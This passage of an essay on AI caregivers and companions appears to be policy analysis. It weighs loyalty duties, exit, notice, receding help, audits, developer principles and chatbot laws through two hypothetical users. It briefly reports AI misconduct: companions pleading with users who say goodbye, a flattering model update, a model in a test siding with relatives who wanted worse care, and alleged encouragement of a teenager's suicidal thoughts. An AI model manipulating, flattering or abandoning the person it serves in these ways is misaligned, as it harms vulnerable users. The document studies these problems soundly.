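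Values and roles can work together if the values set a minimum standard and the role supplies the detail. When an assistant has more than one role, the most protective one should govern how it uses what it learns. If Ruth talks about her husband after supper, as she might to a friend, the assistant shouldn't use that conversation the next morning to sell her something.

Earp and colleagues also identify a dilemma that neither account resolves. Users may feel let down if a companion keeps reminding them that a company runs it for money, but without those reminders they may confide things they would otherwise have kept private. Disappointment seems the smaller harm, at least when a user is about to share her bank details.

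### A duty of loyalty

Fiduciary duties guard against a provider's interests shaping its advice. For example, a doctor shouldn't prescribe a drug because its maker pays her, and a trustee can't sell himself the trust's house at a bargain price. Manzini and colleagues argue that the moral reasons behind these duties plausibly apply to AI developers once people depend on an assistant for things essential to their lives, though they don't claim that doctors' duties themselves apply directly.

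*The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI company is morally responsible for harm from its chatbot, even though it can't foresee everything the chatbot will produce. The paper compares chatbots with novels and video games. Goethe couldn't change *The Sorrows of Young Werther* once a reader had it, or see how the reader was responding. An AI company can monitor use and keeps some control after release, though that control is imperfect. This supports a duty to prevent harm more clearly than a duty of loyalty. Carmakers, for example, must sell safe cars but aren't expected to recommend a rival's.

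Loyalty would require Ruth's provider to choose products for her as if it earned no commission. Inspectors could test this by making the same request with and without the commission and checking whether the recommendation changed. The provider would also have to name Ruth as the person it serves, even if her daughter pays.

The provider would lose income and might charge Ruth more. It might also become overcautious, since it could be sued for a breach of duty. Loyalty also needs limits because an assistant devoted to one user can harm others, as Manzini and colleagues point out.

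The best evidence that such duties change behaviour comes from finance. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (2019), Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi compared American states where advisers owe their clients different duties. They found that a fiduciary duty raised the risk-adjusted returns on clients' annuities by a quarter of a percentage point. Good care is much harder to measure than returns, so a court would find it harder to tell whether an AI caregiver had been loyal.

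### Leaving without losing too much

Ruth is less exposed to a disloyal provider if she can leave it. She mainly needs to take a record of her tablets, recent dose changes, regular payments and standing instructions, which a pharmacist should be able to read as easily as another assistant can. Daniel would want his conversations, but they wouldn't be enough to recreate his companion, because its manner depends partly on a model that the company owns. A companion that didn't plead with him when he said goodbye would help him more.

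Earp and colleagues describe a more complete form of exit, in which people run AI models on their own computers. No company could then change the system, charge more for it or switch it off. This might suit Daniel, but no one would be responsible for keeping Ruth's assistant working, and she would probably come to depend on whichever relative understood the computer.

Portable records carry risks too. A file with Ruth's whole history would be useful to Martin, the suspected fraudster, who might ask her for it. She might also cancel the service while confused and lose her reminders. The provider could close her account whenever she asked but keep the reminders running until someone else confirmed that they had taken them over.

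Little direct evidence shows that portable histories make people less dependent. Dorri and Zwick's theory predicts that they do, but a user might carry a record to a new service and come to rely on that one just as much. Ruth's family could at least check whether she could really leave the assistant. Once a year, while it is still working, they could manage without it for a week, using a paper list and the pharmacist's telephone number.

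### Notice before a change

Earp and colleagues contrast AI providers with a family that can no longer afford a nanny. The parents will usually prepare their child for her departure, and the nanny may worry about how the child will cope. An AI provider has no built-in concern for the user and may find it more profitable to use its computers for something else, so a rule would have to provide the protection that comes from affection in a family.

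Manzini and colleagues think developers should at least take steps to limit the harm when they discontinue a service. They also think developers should stay out of areas where they lack the competence to meet people's needs. Ruth's provider could run the old and new versions side by side on her ordinary requests before replacing the old one. If it were closing, it could transfer her records to a pharmacist and keep someone available by telephone until the new arrangement worked.

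A bankrupt company can't keep its promises of support. England faced the same problem in 2011, when Southern Cross, a company with about 31,000 care-home residents, collapsed. Under the Care Act 2014, councils must meet people's needs when a care provider fails, and a regulator monitors the finances of providers that would be hard to replace. A similar scheme for AI caregivers would need public money or a levy on the companies, but it could keep support going after a company fails.

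Advance notice can also do harm. OpenAI withdrew its overly flattering ChatGPT update within days in April 2025, and users would have been worse off if it had waited three months. Urgent safety fixes should therefore not require notice, but users should still get support afterwards. Kirk and colleagues' trial offers some evidence that how an ending is handled matters, since more people felt worse after saying goodbye to the coldest version of the AI, although they had known it for only a month.

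### Help that recedes

Good exits are less important for someone who needs the product less each month. *AI as Relational Translator* (Xiao and Calvo, 2026) proposes a system that supports relationships between people and then steps back. Its example is migrants from East Asia living in Western countries. When a user says "I'm fine", the system would check whether something was wrong. If the user quarrels with a parent, it could help them see the quarrel in terms of both independence and obligation. It would offer its reading as a guess, because some families prefer to leave things unsaid. Over time, it would teach the user how to handle such conversations and would help less often.

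Xiao and Calvo call success "graduation" and would measure it by whether a person relies less on AI and has more contact with people offline. Both are necessary, so Daniel would not have graduated if he deleted his app but still saw nobody.

Their proposal is conceptual and has not been tested in a trial. Research in schools offers better evidence that the form of help matters. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did better in practice than students without AI, but scored 17 percent worse when they later had to work alone. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. Friendship is different from mathematics, but Daniel might also learn more from a companion that asked what he wanted to tell a colleague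 than from one that wrote the message for him.

Gradually withdrawing help reduces enfeeblement, but it also reduces revenue if the provider charges by use. It can also harm the user if it's badly timed. An assistant might see Ruth manage her tablets for a good week and stop reminding her just before a bad one. It should therefore offer to do less, watch how she manages and be ready to resume. She can refuse the offer. Many people never want to do their own accounts again, and they aren't enfeebled in any way that matters.

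### Other people, and what professional carers want

Other people can notice what an assistant misses. They also provide company that it may be unable to replace, as the trial with first-term university students suggested. Respess notes that enthusiasts present care robots either as replacements for human labour or as tools that support it. On the second view, AI should be a partner to human carers, so it might keep records and watch for falls while a person does the washing and sits down for a cup of tea.

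In *We Are the Dirty Hands*, Andrea Green and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professional carers about an imaginary system of this kind. Eighteen were aides who look after older people at home, and six were nursing assistants in care facilities. The system had sensors around the house, a voice assistant for the older person and an app that warned the carer about risks.

Many of the home aides didn't see the technology as a partner. One thought it would bring less stress but also "cut down our hours". Another said that if it succeeded, the caregiver would disappear. The aides also expected to be blamed for problems with equipment that nobody had taught them to use. One had already been blamed when a heated toilet burned a client. The nursing assistants were less worried about their jobs, because their patients need so much hands-on help. But one remembered an earlier system that made her answer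 50 questions per patient.

The carers disagreed about cameras. Footage could prove that a client had hit or racially abused them, which families sometimes refuse to believe. It could also make ordinary care look like neglect to a relative who saw only ten seconds of it. The carers' suggestions included a sign to show when the family is watching, and separate privacy settings for the camera on the carer and the camera on the client. Green and colleagues add that an alert should state what the carer should do and when to pass the problem to someone else. Otherwise, a carer alone in a house may have to judge whether a change in someone's walk is a medical emergency.

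A system that suited carers could still be bad for Ruth. Workshop participants' designs for tracking clients included a leash and an ankle monitor, and one aide welcomed the idea of catching a client with diabetes who had secretly eaten chocolate. Ruth should therefore have a say in what her carers see. The workshops were small and about a product that doesn't exist, and all the aides were Pacific Islanders, so the findings can't show how common such views are. But they are good evidence of problems that designers will miss if they ask only older people and their families.

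Earp and colleagues cite early evidence that people who get immediate help from AI agents come to expect the same from humans. If Ruth's assistant answers at once and never sounds tired, she may become less patient with her daughter. It would be better for the assistant to leave some jobs to the daughter than for designers to make it slower or more irritable.

### Contesting a decision

Suppose the assistant misreads a hospital letter and stops ordering one of Ruth's medicines. She needs a record in plain words of what it did and why, a way to undo whatever can be undone, and a phone number answered by a person with the authority to overrule the system. She needs the phone number because a complaint typed into the conversation may never reach the company, as Lange observed of companion apps.

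Manzini and colleagues suggest borrowing shared decision-making from medicine, where the doctor contributes medical knowledge and the patient knowledge of her own life. They warn against asking users for so many approvals that they stop reading the requests. A restriction could also lapse when the situation that prompted it ends, as Xu and colleagues propose for assessments of vulnerability. Ruth then wouldn't have to keep arguing in June about a concern the assistant raised in March.

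Staff are expensive, and Martin could also ring the number himself or coach Ruth while she rang. For irreversible actions, such as sending away her savings, a short wait before an override takes effect is worth the annoyance. European data protection law already gives people a right to human review of some important decisions that are fully automated. But a right of appeal helps Ruth only if she knows there is something to appeal against, and she is unlikely to notice that her assistant has started recommending one brand of tablet organiser slightly more often.

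### Outside oversight

Auditors could check for changes in an AI's behavior on a user's behalf. They could open test accounts, pose as a frail widow or a lonely young man, and send the same messages before and after every update. De Freitas and colleagues used roughly this method to audit how AI companions respond to goodbyes, without reading real users' conversations.

Some evidence exists only inside the company, such as the experiments it has run on users and the targets it sets its staff. If Daniel's companion stops encouraging him to go out on Fridays, only internal records will show whether the company removed the behaviour because it reduced use. The California Legislature's *SB 1119*, a new law on children and chatbots, defines an audit as an independent third party's assessment of a company's internal controls, processes and systems. An auditor who looked only at these might confirm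 that a company had a procedure for spotting dependence without learning whether its users were becoming dependent.

Auditors also have a reason to be lenient if the company chooses and pays them. Publishing audit results would help. An earlier version of the bill, described in the California Legislature's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, would have created a public complaints system, given researchers access to anonymised audit data and required an annual report by the state's attorney general. These measures would let outsiders check the auditors as well as the companies.

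### What developers have promised

Two of the largest AI developers have written rules about reliance. One is Anthropic, whose constitution for Claude treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn to write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but they may not direct it to manipulate users against the users' interests.

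In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on real-world ties to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Under this section, models should support people's connections with others and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

Anthropic's test of reflection works well for Ruth, who would gladly endorse her reminders. It is harder to apply to Daniel, because the system must guess what he would think of his nightly conversations if he reflected on them. OpenAI's rule is easier to apply to him, but a model could follow it in every reply and still be the only one he talks to.

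*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97 percent of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50 percent for the previous version. An automated grader scored the model's responses by the company's own standard, but the test didn't measure whether users came to rely on the model less. Sharma and colleagues' study of disempowerment in Claude conversations used data from the month before Anthropic published its constitution, so it can't show whether the constitution helped. Written principles also don't ensure good conduct under pressure. In the CareDistance test, Claude Sonnet 5 often gave in to relatives who wanted worse care for a patient.

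Such documents are still useful because outsiders can compare them with how the models behave. But each company can rewrite its own document, and Ruth can't enforce any of them.

### What the law requires

Laws are harder for a company to rewrite, but those in the United States deal mainly with suicide, children and AI presented as human. One example is California's SB 243. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and most of its duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

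The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a published protocol for responding to talk of suicide or self-harm. They must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An earlier version also required regular independent audits with published summaries, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final text doesn't.

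The law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Ruth's assistant probably qualifies because it talks with her after supper. If it only managed her tablets and bills, the law might not cover it, although she would depend on it just as much.

SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, goes further, but it protects only people under 18, so Daniel is six years too old to be covered. OpenAI supported the law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. California statutes ordinarily take effect the following January. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) reports that companies will have to commission independent audits and prevent chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support. By default, children will get no more than one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Companies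 must also alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

New York also acted on chatbots in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Its law on AI companions took effect that November and protects adults too. Companies must detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services, and remind them at least every three hours of continuous use that they aren't talking to a human. Daniel already knows this, so the reminder may do little for him.

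In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that addressed dependence more directly. They barred providers from designing products with the goal of replacing social contact or inducing dependence. Providers also had to offer an easy way to leave, give warning before withdrawing a feature, and guide older users to name an emergency contact. These provisions match several of the conditions for safe care, but a ban on design goals is hard to enforce because a company can say it didn't intend to cause dependence.

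American courts may extend the law further. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old for whom California named Adam's Law, died by suicide, and his parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI designed it to make users psychologically dependent. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. Such suits concern harm that users have already suffered. No American law described here would stop Ruth's provider from taking a commission on her shopping or require it to give her a year's notice before closing.

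### Different designs for Ruth and Daniel

Ruth and Daniel need the same protections, but in nearly opposite forms.

| Condition | For Ruth | For Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Advice that ignores commissions | A flat fee, so the provider gains nothing from longer conversations |
| Exit | Reminders continue until a person takes over | He can leave at once, without pleading |
| Receding help | She keeps the decisions, and gets more help as she grows frailer | The companion does less as he finds other company |
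| Other people | Her daughter and pharmacist hold the list of tablets | It encourages him to see people, but reports to nobody |
| Contesting | A person answers the telephone | He can see and change how it steers him |
| Oversight | Inspectors count missed doses and failed handovers | Inspectors check goodbyes and what it tells him about his friends |
| Notice | Months, with a tested handover | Weeks, with a proper goodbye |

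Each design could harm the other user. If Ruth's assistant used Daniel's design, it would treat her heavy use as a warning sign and gradually withdraw, and she would start missing tablets. Under Ruth's design, Daniel's app would send reports to his family and be harder to leave, and he would have a dependable service for a need he could meet elsewhere.

Ruth and Daniel also differ in the protection they need most urgently. Ruth needs a second person who has the same information as the assistant, because even a loyal provider can have an outage. Daniel has time to recover from an outage, but he is in more danger from a business that earns more when he stays in, so how he pays may matter more than any on-screen warning.

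However, a provider can't sort its customers into two groups by age alone. Ruth's evening conversations are more like Daniel's use than like her own reminders to take her tablets. If she joined a lunch club, the assistant could reasonably talk to her less but keep ordering her prescriptions. If Daniel broke his leg, he would need a design like Ruth's for a few months, with meals, medicines and a colleague with his spare key. Once he could manage the stairs, the app should offer to stop ordering his meals.
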